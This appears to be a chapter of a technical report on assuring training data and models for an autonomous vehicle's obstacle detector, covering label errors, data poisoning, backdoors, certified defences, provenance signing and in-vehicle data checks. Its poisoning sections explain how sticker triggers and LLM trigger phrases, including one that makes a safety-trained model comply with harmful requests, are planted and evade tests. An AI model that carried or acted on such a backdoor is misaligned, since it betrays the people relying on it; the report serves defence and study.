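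Label errors are a particular concern in collections of hard cases. Developers often build these tougher tests from examples that a model gets wrong, but a model also appears to fail when the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that this selection concentrates label errors. In one such benchmark, human checkers judged 36 per cent of the labels to be wrong.

### Missing cases, sensor bias and leakage

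Even correctly labelled images are inadequate training data if they come from too narrow a source. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of network on each of four large collections of chest X-rays and tested them on all four. Three of the collections each come from a single American institution and the fourth from a Spanish hospital. One of the four contains no children. One network trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital correctly cleared 88 per cent of the negative cases there but only 34 per cent at Stanford. It caught about nine in ten positive cases at both, so the main change was a large increase in false alarms.

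Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network to identify which collection an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. Scanners, image processing and embedded text leave traces that have nothing to do with disease, and a diagnostic network can use them as shortcuts. It can also use chest drains and breathing tubes, which mostly appear in patients already known to be ill. The detector could learn a similar shortcut if its training images came from a fleet of test cars with the same camera model mounted at the same height. It might learn to judge a vehicle's distance from where the wheels appear in the image, and then misjudge distance when used on a taller car.

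Leakage of test examples into the training data hides weaknesses like these. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, lists the common ways it happens in driving data. One frame of a video goes into the training data and the next into the test data, or the test cars drive the same streets in the same weather as the training cars. The paper cites work on two public mapping datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, in which the same places recur in the training and test sets. Measured performance dropped significantly when researchers divided the data by location.

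For example, suppose that the obstacle detector misses one obstacle in 5,000 in new scenes and none in scenes it has already seen. If half of the test pictures are near-copies of training pictures, the measured miss rate is one in 10,000, half the true rate for new scenes. More pictures of the same kind would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong figure. Software can search for near-copies by comparing short fingerprints of the images, which barely change when an image is slightly altered. Two pictures of the same junction from different angles may have quite different fingerprints, so splitting the data by place and date is safer.

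### Tracing a hazard back to the data

These faults concern safety engineers only when they can lead to harm. Abbaspour and colleagues adapt four established methods to link the faults to possible harm.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each planned property of the dataset. For example, they apply "less" to "pictures of pedestrians at night" and ask what would happen if there were too few. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident. For the obstacle detector, "the car does not brake for a pedestrian at night" might be traced to "the network misses dark figures", then to "few such figures in the training data", and then to "the test cars drove mostly in office hours". Failure mode and effects analysis starts from each possible fault in collection or labelling and traces its effect on the vehicle. System-theoretic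 process analysis looks for unsafe actions that arise from interactions between parts that each work as intended, such as when a shift in the incoming data leads a sound model to a bad decision.

The analyses produce requirements that engineers can test. In a worked example, Abbaspour and colleagues require at least 10,000 images for training and validation, all annotated. A delivery of 11,000 images with 9,500 annotated fails because 1,500 are not annotated. Another requirement is that no more than 70 per cent of a pedestrian's body be hidden, so a pedestrian who is 70.1 per cent hidden fails. The engineers also use their experience to guess at likely errors, such as a network mistaking shadows for obstacles, and use simulators to produce scenes where these might occur.

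Checks of this type establish that labels exist and follow the rules, but an image with boxes around only nine of its ten pedestrians still counts as annotated. To measure the error rate, independent people have to label a sample again. By the 3/p rule for successful tests, they would need to check about 3,000 labels without finding an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. None of the four public datasets in the table comes near that standard.

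### How poisoning works

Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the model learns behaviour chosen by an attacker. To use the sticker backdoor in the obstacle detector, the attacker must be able to influence some of the training examples and later put the sticker in front of a camera. They do not need access to the training computers, the weights or the rest of the data.

Suppose the attacker works for a company that supplies pictures. They photograph vans with the sticker and deliver the pictures without boxes around the vans. Early in training, the network detects these vans like any others, but the labels mark no van, so each picture produces a large error. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce this error. If the network learned to ignore all vans, thousands of ordinary van pictures would produce errors instead. Only the sticker distinguishes the two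 groups, so the weights gradually change until the sticker suppresses the detection.

In symbols, the training program minimises

Σ error(f(x), y) over clean pictures + Σ error(f(x with trigger), attacker's label) over poisoned pictures,

and a large network f can make both sums small at once. The clean pictures contain no stickers, so they offer almost no resistance to what the network is learning about stickers. The test pictures contain none either, and the measured accuracy stays where it was.

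Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this on road signs in *BadNets* (2017). Their poisoned network classified American stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a small sticker, and it made the same mistake on a real stop sign near their office with a yellow sticky note on it. On signs without stickers, it performed almost as well as an unpoisoned network.

Poisoned pictures are also hard to spot by eye. If 250 of the detector's five million training pictures contain the sticker and inspectors look at a random 1 per cent of all the pictures, they have a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one poisoned picture. But they would see only a van without a box, and a missing box is the most common error in all four datasets that Penquitt and colleagues examined. The inspectors would probably add the box and move on. An attacker can also avoid using wrong labels. In *Label-Consistent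 Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Turner, Tsipras and Madry planted backdoors with correctly labelled images by changing only their pixels.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

Researchers used to describe the strength of an attack as a percentage of the training data, which implied that large models were safer because 0.1 per cent of a vast collection is more than most attackers could supply. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

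The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

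The team measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the output (how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 means the text is visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with only 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data (420,000 of 260 billion tokens), about a twentieth of their share for the smallest model.

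The pattern recurred in smaller experiments. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had been trained to refuse harmful requests, to comply when a request contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The models still behaved normally without the trigger.

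A near-constant number of poisoned documents makes sense if clean text rarely contains the trigger, because training on clean text would then do little to remove the backdoor. The pretraining experiments covered only gibberish and a change of language, and the largest model was far smaller than today's leading systems. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the extensive further training that a commercial model receives before release. They also studied only text, so the figure of 250 cannot be assumed to hold for pictures of vans. Even so, the result makes "our dataset is too big to poison" a poor argument in a safety case.

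Poisoning can also do harm without a trigger. For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues mixed false medical articles written by another language model into a standard collection of training text. In one experiment they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with misinformation about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate. The resulting model gave 4.8 per cent more harmful answers. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual tests of medical knowledge.

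Plenty of ordinary text contradicts false claims about vaccines, so there is less reason here to expect the number of articles needed to stay constant as the training data grow. As a defence, Alber and colleagues compared the models' statements with a database of established medical relationships, which caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. This check on the output relies on a trustworthy list of medical facts, and no such list exists for what a detector will encounter on the road ahead.

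### Backdoors that no test can find

If attackers can train the whole model, they can hide a backdoor far better. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) for the case where a customer pays an outside company to train a model and then checks the result.

Their first construction uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a small routine that treats part of each input, such as the least significant bits of the pixels, as a message and a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. The key holder can get a chosen answer for almost any picture by changing it invisibly, but a tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. The proof shows that no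 efficient tester can find even one input on which the clean and altered models differ, provided that secure signatures exist. Most cryptographers accept that assumption, and online banking depends on it.

An inspector who reads the code would notice the routine. The second construction removes this weakness for one simple class of model, whose first-layer weights are random numbers that stay fixed during training. The company draws those numbers from a subtly skewed distribution. An inspector who has all the weights and the training data still cannot tell them from normally drawn random numbers, as long as a certain problem about high-dimensional lattices is hard to solve. Cryptographers also rely on this problem being hard.

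Neither proof covers a supplier who can only contribute pictures, and the second does not extend to deep networks like the obstacle detector's. But the first shows that a customer who receives a finished model from an untrusted company cannot establish by testing alone that it has no backdoor. The customer has to control or verify the training instead.

### Filtering, searching and retraining

Against weaker attackers, developers can look for bad examples before or after training. In one common method, they run every picture through a trained network and record the activity inside it. Within a class, the activity for poisoned pictures often differs from that for clean ones along some direction, so the developers remove the pictures furthest out along it and train again. This works only if the poison leaves a strong enough trace, and an attacker who knows the method can choose examples that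 look more typical. Rare but genuine scenes are also outliers, and removing the only pictures of overturned lorries, for example, makes the detector worse.

Automatic searches miss many label errors, even when nobody has planted them deliberately. Of the several methods Penquitt and colleagues tested, the best on the Cityscapes images ranked an object detector's apparent false positives by the detector's confidence. At its best setting, it found 44 per cent of the real errors, and 28 per cent of its warnings were correct. More elaborate methods that had done well on artificial errors did worse. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* reports that up to 66 per cent of the errors in KITTI's pedestrian labels went undetected, and that careless correction could add more errors than it removed.

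Another approach is to find the training examples that do damage. Li, Li and Chen (2026), in *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, tested this on a simulated robot that uses a learned risk predictor to steer around obstacles. They estimated whether the weight changes caused by each training example improved or worsened predictions in dangerous situations. After they removed the most harmful 10 per cent of examples, the prediction error fell by 35.6 per cent and collisions on a course with 16 obstacles fell from three to none. The method needs trustworthy examples of the situations in question. If none of these contains the sticker, the method can't detect the damage done by the poisoned pictures of vans, and they stay in the training data.

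Other tools search the finished model for a trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Wang, Yao and colleagues, computes for each class the smallest patch that makes the network assign every image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the patch probably resembles a planted trigger. The search works best for small, fixed patterns. It can miss triggers that spread over the whole image, and it cannot find a trigger that depends on a secret signature.

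Developers can also try to weaken the backdoor by training the model further on data they trust. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In *BadNets*, the backdoor partly survived when the researchers retrained the American sign network on Swedish signs, and the trigger still lowered accuracy on those signs by about 25 percentage points. Developers who don't know the trigger can't measure whether the retraining has worked.

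### Certified defences

A certified defence guarantees that a stated number of poisoned examples cannot change a given answer, instead of searching for those examples. The simplest such defence to follow is deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of, say, 50 shares. The developers train a separate model on each share, and the 50 models vote on every new picture.

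One added or removed example affects a single share and therefore at most one model. In the worst case, that model takes its vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Suppose that 38 models vote "van", 9 vote "empty road" and 3 vote for something else. The lead is 29, and

(38 − 9) / 2 = 14.5.

After 14 poisoned examples, "van" still wins by at least 24 to 23, but a fifteenth could change the result. The argument holds for any trigger and any level of attacker skill. It counts additions and removals, so if the fixed rule depends on a picture's content, an altered picture may count as two changes because it can leave one share and enter another.

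The drawback is that each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. With 50 shares of 1,000 images, a single model was right 56 per cent of the time on average, and the vote was right 70 per cent of the time. An ordinary network trained on all the images reaches about 90 per cent. For half of the test images, the vote was correct and certified against at least nine poisoned examples. With 250 shares, the accuracy of the vote fell to 56 per cent and the typical guarantee fell to five examples, because the models were so poor that they rarely agreed by a wide margin.

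The obstacle detector would need a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 networks, to certify an answer against 250 poisoned pictures. At 25 megabytes each, the networks would fill over 12 gigabytes, and the car would have to run them all for every camera image. The guarantee also covers only the stability of the answer, not its correctness. If a contractor uses the same faulty labelling rule throughout the training data, all the networks will make the same mistake.

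The certificate also requires that an attacker can reach the models only through the shares. Developers often start from weights published by someone else, and *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that medical researchers readily share trained models this way. If all 50 models start from the same poisoned file, one alteration can change every vote, and the certificate no longer holds. Developers therefore need to know where both the starting weights and the pictures came from.

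## Recording and verifying where data and models come from

Provenance is a record of where data or a model came from and what people have done to it since. It counts as safety evidence only if someone can detect later changes, including changes to the record itself.

### Checksums and hashes

The simplest check on a file is a checksum. A program adds up the file's bytes, keeps the last 32 bits of the total and stores them with the file. Anyone who repeats the sum later and gets a different result knows that the file has changed. The sum stays the same if two bytes trade places, but a cyclic redundancy code (CRC) detects the swap. To compute a CRC, a program treats the file as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carries, and keeps the remainder. Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015), in *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms to Ensure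 Critical Data*, a report for the FAA, found that CRCs are often far better than checksums at detecting errors, and that published standards are sometimes wrong about which method is good enough.

Damage goes unnoticed if the damaged file still matches its check value. A well-chosen 32-bit CRC over the obstacle detector's 200 million bits always detects one or two flipped bits. If the damage scrambles the file at random, the chance of a match is one in 2³², or about one in 4.3 billion.

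An attacker can choose changes that evade a CRC. Anyone can compute a CRC, so an intruder who replaces the file can usually replace the stored value too. If the stored value is out of reach, the intruder can alter the weights and then solve for four bytes elsewhere in the file that restore the original remainder. In the detector, this leaves the attacker in control of all but four of the 25 million weights.

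A cryptographic hash prevents this kind of repair. SHA-256, the most common one, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and the fastest known way to find a file with a given hash is to try about 2²⁵⁶ files. A dishonest supplier has an easier task, because they can prepare two files with the same hash, have the harmless one approved and deliver the other. Finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is also far beyond any computer.

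### Signatures and hash trees

A hash check is only as trustworthy as the reference hash it uses. To address this, the publisher can use a private key to compute a digital signature from the file's hash, which anyone with the matching public key can check. An intruder who changes the file cannot produce a new valid signature without the private key. However, users still need to obtain the right public key, and anyone who steals the private key can produce signatures that pass the check.

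If a developer signs a single hash of a whole dataset, checking one record requires reading every record. A hash tree avoids this. For a dataset of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, the developer hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 values. Each further round halves the number. After 20 rounds a single value remains, called the root, and the developer signs only that.

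To check one record, a verifier hashes it and then needs just the neighbouring hash at each level:

h₀ = H(record), hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ joined with sₖ) for k = 1 to 20,

where H is the hash function and sₖ is the neighbour at level k, placed on the left or the right according to its position in the tree. If h₂₀ equals the signed root, the record belongs to the approved set. The 20 neighbours take up 640 bytes, while a list of all the record hashes would take about 34 megabytes. For the detector's five million training pictures, the proof needs 23 hashes. Each record has to contain the label as well as the picture, or someone could delete the box around a van without affecting the root.

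The tree also helps locate a change. If two copies of the dataset have different roots, an engineer can compare the hashes of their halves, follow the half that differs, and repeat until reaching an altered record after 20 steps.

### The precedent of navigation databases

Airliners have relied on stored navigation data since the 1970s, and aviation rules limit how much corruption the data may contain. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) sorts the data into classes by what could happen if they were wrong. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation, for many years set a maximum error probability for each class.

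| Class | Assurance level | Chance that using corrupted data endangers life | ICAO's error target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as the position of a runway threshold | 1 | High | 10⁻⁸ |
| Essential | 2 | Low | 10⁻⁵ |
| Routine | 3 | Very low | 10⁻³ |

A 32-bit CRC misses random corruption with probability 2⁻³² ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 43 times below the target for critical data, so it would meet that target even if every transfer corrupted the file. A 16-bit CRC misses about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which on the same assumption would be enough for routine data but narrowly fail for essential data. A CRC can detect only changes made after it is computed, so if a clerk types in the wrong coordinate beforehand, the error will pass every CRC check on its way to the cockpit.

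The aviation standard DO-200B covers the rest of the path. Data typically pass from a national authority to a data provider, then to the avionics manufacturer and finally to the airline, according to the FAA's *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016). The parties agree on data quality requirements, which set the accuracy, resolution, assurance level, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format. The assurance level determines how thoroughly each company must verify and validate the data.

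The FAA reviews the supplier's process rather than each new database, and issues a letter of acceptance that lets the supplier send out updates without a new design approval for every aircraft. The supplier must audit itself at least once a year, attach a statement to each release listing known deviations and alterations, and report within 72 hours any confirmed error that could affect safety. It must also keep records of its protection against intentional corruption, with stricter controls for more critical data. Before 2005, the FAA had no means of overseeing these databases.

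Much of this would suit training data, which also change too often for a regulator to approve each version, but passing trust down the chain needs more care. In aviation, a company that receives data from an accepted supplier or an official source doesn't have to validate them again. That is reasonable for the position of a runway threshold, which a surveyor can measure. But whether a half-hidden cyclist needs a bounding box depends on the labelling rules, and an error in those rules would pass through every later link.

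### Versioned datasets and signed steps

The closest thing to such a process for AI is voluntary guidance, *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends that organisations sign the original version of a dataset and that anyone who later revises the data sign the revision. It also recommends keeping the history in a signed ledger where people can add entries but not alter old ones. If someone permanently crops or resizes a picture, the new version should be added as a separate entry with a note of the change. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, the guidance recommends that developers abort the run and audit the whole database.

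Hashes almost completely defeat one cheap attack on image collections. Many large collections are lists of web addresses, some of which belong to expired domains. Anyone who buys such a domain can swap the pictures that later users download. According to the guidance, buying enough domains to poison a collection effectively costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and $60 for a collection called COYO-700M. If the list includes a hash of each original picture, the downloader can discard the replacements.

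Hashes don't protect against changes an attacker makes before the data is hashed. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month at known times, so someone can insert false statements just before a snapshot and leave the editors no time to remove them. According to the guidance, attackers could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. Random snapshot times or a waiting period for edits would help, but only if the editors recognise the bad edits. Pages that a program collects from the open web have no approved original to hash.

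Many people and programs also handle a dataset after collection. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes two frameworks from ordinary software, SLSA and in-toto, for recording what happened at each step. A signed record lists the builder (the system that ran the step), its instructions and parameters, the environment variables and the hashes of all inputs. For the detector, the output hash in the labelling record must match an input hash in the training record. If an engineer edits the labels between those steps without recording the change, the hashes will not match.

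### Signing models

Model signing extends the same idea to the finished weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released the first stable version of its signing tool in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that users of public model collections at the time had no indication that an uploaded model matched what its developers had trained.

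*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a separate file that lists the hash of every file in the model package and carries one signature over the whole list. The package usually includes settings as well as weights, so verification also fails if someone swaps an old settings file into a new model. Publishers can sign with their own long-term keys or with Sigstore, a service that ties short-lived keys to a login identity and records each signature in a public log. If an attacker uses Sigstore to sign something in a company's name, the company can find the signature in that log.

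Users should check the signature whenever a model changes hands. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) explains that even a well-protected download site's security controls do not protect a file once it is copied to a mirror, a company's internal storage or a computer without a network connection. Vehicle factories and hospitals are likely to use all three.

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check the signatures on its Granite language models. Large publishers have begun to sign their models, but there is less evidence that users check the signatures.

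### The signed file and the file that runs

A careful check can still apply to the wrong file. Developers usually sign the full-precision weights, but the device runs a quantised version, which stores the weights as coarser numbers and is often made by someone else. If that person signs the quantised file, the signature shows who signed it but not whether the conversion was faithful. Verifying the conversion requires repeating it and getting exactly the same bytes.

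*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether outsiders could reproduce the most popular quantised language models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. Of 198 repositories, 148 made the necessary source material available, but none recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to quantise the model. For comparison, independent rebuilds reproduce more than 96 per cent of the packages in the Debian operating system.

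Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the main quantised files from the published descriptions of four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Without the missing details, none of the recreated files matched the originals. One unrecorded detail was whether the compiler had merged multiplications with additions, which changes the rounding. Some models also used an unpublished recipe for how coarsely to round each layer. With both details supplied, seven of eight files matched exactly on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on ARM processors.

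A verifier that accepts small differences as rounding noise could miss changes to the model. In these experiments, noise of that size could hide evenly scattered changes to about 0.2 per cent of the weights, or 50,000 weights in the detector. A more targeted change escaped the statistical test altogether. Liu and Tsai therefore rely on exact matches, and found one compiler setting that gave identical files on all the platforms they tested with almost no loss of quality. The maker of the detector controls its own conversion, so it can fix these settings in advance and sign the converted file together with a record of how it was made.

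### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists a product's components. The two main formats for software now have versions for AI. CycloneDX has a machine-learning bill of materials, and SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for models and datasets. An entry for the detector would name the starting weights, the dataset versions, the libraries and their hashes. If a library or a supplier's pictures later prove faulty, the maker can look up which models it built with them.

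Most public models come with too little information to fill in such a list. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found training datasets declared for only 7.1 per cent of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, and a starting model named for 29.6 per cent. Where the record is missing, investigators can compare models statistically, but this gives only weak evidence of ancestry. In one comparison in Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports*, models from the Qwen family made up 28.1 per cent of the nearest relatives of NVIDIA models known to descend from Qwen weights, and 20.4 per cent of the nearest relatives of models NVIDIA had built from its own weights. That difference is too small to settle the ancestry of any single model.

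### File formats that can run code

Some model files can run harmful code on the computer that opens them. Pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding the model, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) illustrates this with a model file containing a command that deletes everything on the disk. Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store only numbers and their descriptions in a fixed layout, so loading the weights doesn't require running anything from the file.

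Pickle is still common. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3 per cent), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Hugging Face's scanner had results for 8,859 of the files and labelled 21 "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution".

Those labels are a poor guide to how many files are malicious. In tests by Qin and colleagues, the scanner that Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. The researchers also counted its warnings about the "unsafe" group as false alarms. Their own scanner traces what each instruction would do without running it. It caught all 92 malicious examples in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. Another option is a loader that permits only listed operations, but one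 such loader blocked 51 of 252 harmless models.

Developers often use models that have been flagged as security risks. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. At least one open-source project referred to 3,757 of them, or 22.1 per cent. They then analysed recurring patterns in how Python programs load these models, and found no evidence in any pattern that the program verified where the model came from. Since a flag may mean only that a model uses a risky format, the study is better evidence of missing checks than of how many attacks occur.

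Switching to Safetensors removes the danger only from the weights file. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, 1.74 per cent of the total, contain their own code for loading or running the model. A safe format also does not affect what the weights do. The sticker backdoor consists of ordinary numbers, so it would load from a Safetensors file without warning.

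### Proving that a model came from its data

All these records depend on the trainer to state honestly which dataset went into training and which weights came out. A trainer could sign the approved dataset, train on another one, and sign the resulting weights.

The most direct check is to repeat the training and compare the hashes of the two sets of weights. This requires the same data in the same order, the same random starting values, the same libraries and usually the same type of hardware. Even the order of additions matters, because it affects rounding. In the common 32-bit number format, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in whatever order they become ready, and the small differences grow over millions of training steps until the two sets of weights have different hashes. Developers can force a fixed order, which slows training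 somewhat, but the verifier still has to repeat the whole training run.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues tried to reduce that cost in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, with a record of the data used in between. The verifier picks some intervals, repeats only those, and accepts the proof if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. The saving comes at a price in certainty. Suppose that a run has 1,000 intervals, a dishonest trainer has faked ten of them, and the verifier repeats 100 at random. The chance of missing all ten is about

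0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

The verifier would have to repeat about 260 intervals to bring this down to 5 per cent. Jia and colleagues had the verifier choose the intervals in which the weights changed most, because they assumed cheating would show up there.

Attackers could exploit both that assumption and the tolerance for rounding. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed how someone with a finished model could invent a training history for it. The forger makes up intermediate weights, then slightly alters the training examples until each interval, when repeated, ends close enough to the next set of weights. This took much less computation than real training. A verifier could catch the altered examples by checking each one against a signed hash tree, but this doesn't make the method secure in general. In *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than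 You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues, including some of the method's inventors, found forgeries that needed even less computation. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how training behaves.

In an attested pipeline, the computer certifies the training as it happens. *Building Trust in AI*, by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, describes a prototype from Intel's research laboratory. Each stage first checks that its inputs match the signed output of the previous stage. The training runs in a protected area of the processor, which hashes the code, data and settings and signs the results with a key held in hardware. A public log stores the signed records. In Intel's tests, these steps made the pipeline 6 to 8 per cent slower, so a ten-day run would take 14 to 19 hours longer, whereas repeating the run to check it would take another ten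 days.

This is currently the most practical of the three methods for a safety case, although the figures come from an early prototype by a company that sells the processors. It also makes the safety case depend on the hardware, so the argument has to cover the hardware's weaknesses.

### Approved data can still be wrong

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved certain data and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the data are true. A signed copy of ImageNet's test set would pass every check despite the wrong labels that Volkov and colleagues found on about 12 per cent of its images. The contractor who photographs vans with stickers can sign the pictures as easily as an honest contractor can. Google (2025) likewise states that model signing protects users, assuming that nobody has compromised the training computers.

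The NSA guidance suggests that buyers ask dataset and model providers for a formal certificate that their systems are free of known compromised data. Such a certificate can't rule out poisoning that the provider has failed to detect, so buyers still need independent relabelling of a sample and the other checks on content.

Provenance is most useful after one of those checks finds a problem. If an inspector discovers the sticker in a few pictures, the signed records identify the supplier and the other pictures in the same delivery. The maker can then remove the whole delivery, retrain, and use the bill of materials to find every vehicle running a model trained on it. Without the records, the maker would have to suspect all five million pictures and every model trained on them.

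## Checking sensor, map and navigation data in operation

A maker can use a signature to confirm that a car is running the approved weights, but can't check the camera's next image this way because nobody could approve it in advance. If that image is false, late or unlike anything in the tests, even a sound model on a sound computer can give a dangerous answer. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that in complex surroundings it is hard to tell when a system has left its operational design domain.

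### Drifting sensors

A faulty sensor can keep delivering data in the right format. Hodge and colleagues cite a camera that produces blurred pictures, a worn mounting that vibrates, and a temperature module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. The inputs no longer resemble the training data, although the right answers have not changed.

Suppose that the car works out an obstacle's distance from the point where it touches the road in the picture. If the camera sits h = 1.4 metres above the road and sees that point at an angle θ below the horizontal, the distance is

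d = h / tan θ.

For an obstacle 28 metres away, θ is 2.86 degrees. Suppose a knock then tips the camera down by half a degree. The network still puts its box in the right place in the picture, but the software assumes the old mounting angle, so it calculates θ as 2.36 degrees and the distance as 34 metres. A car that needs 28 metres to react and stop from 60 km/h now starts to respond at 24 metres and hits the obstacle at about 26 km/h.

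The car can use lane markings to check the camera's alignment. On a straight, level stretch of road, the markings appear to meet at a point on the horizon. If that point stays shifted in the image over many kilometres, the camera has probably moved.

### Late messages and old maps

The detector's output then travels over the vehicle's network to the brake controller. If it arrives 0.3 seconds late, a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h has already moved 5 metres. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, has standardised checks for these messages. The sender adds a counter that goes up by one with each message, and a CRC computed over the data, the counter and an identifier for the type of message. The receiver recalculates the CRC, compares the counter with the previous one and times the gap between messages.

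| Fault | What the receiver finds |
|---|---|
| Corrupted message | The CRC does not match |
| Lost message | The counter has skipped a value |
| Repeated message | The counter has not moved |
| Message of the wrong type | The CRC does not match, because it covers the identifier |
| Sender has stopped | No valid message arrives within the time limit |

One check can catch a fault that another misses. A four-bit counter has 16 values, so a loss of exactly 16 messages leaves no gap in the count. If the sender transmits every 20 milliseconds, that loss causes over 300 milliseconds of silence, which a 100-millisecond limit on the time between messages catches. If a queue delays every message by the same 0.3 seconds, none of the checks in the table detects it. To detect the delay, the receiver needs the time the camera took the picture, and the clocks on both computers need to be synchronized.

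A CRC does not stop an intruder, so AUTOSAR also specifies message authentication codes, short codes that only holders of a shared secret key can produce. The sender computes the code from the message and a freshness value, such as a counter that never repeats under the same key, so the receiver can reject a replayed message. One AUTOSAR profile shortens the code to 24 bits to save space, which gives a guessed code a 1 in 16.8 million chance of being accepted. At 1,000 forged messages a second, an intruder would need 4.7 hours on average to succeed, and the receiver could notice the millions of failed checks. The codes do not protect against an intruder who has taken over a sender, because that sender still has the key, or against wrong measurements, such as the tilted camera's distances, which are sent with valid codes.

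An old map passes its signature check too. Suppose that a given stretch of road changes once in five years on average and the car receives a new map every 90 days. At a random moment the map is 45 days old on average, and about 2.4 per cent of stretches have changed since. On a route of 40 stretches, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.976⁴⁰ ≈ 62%.

An expiry date limits the age of the map, as the 28-day update cycle does for airliners' navigation databases, but a map that is still in date can lack roadworks that began this morning. To detect them, the car has to compare the map with its camera images.

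### False satellite positions

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals are very weak, and the civilian formats are public. A jammer drowns out the signals, which an aircraft's crew usually notices at once. A spoofer transmits counterfeit signals from which the receiver calculates a false position or time, sometimes with no warning in the cockpit.

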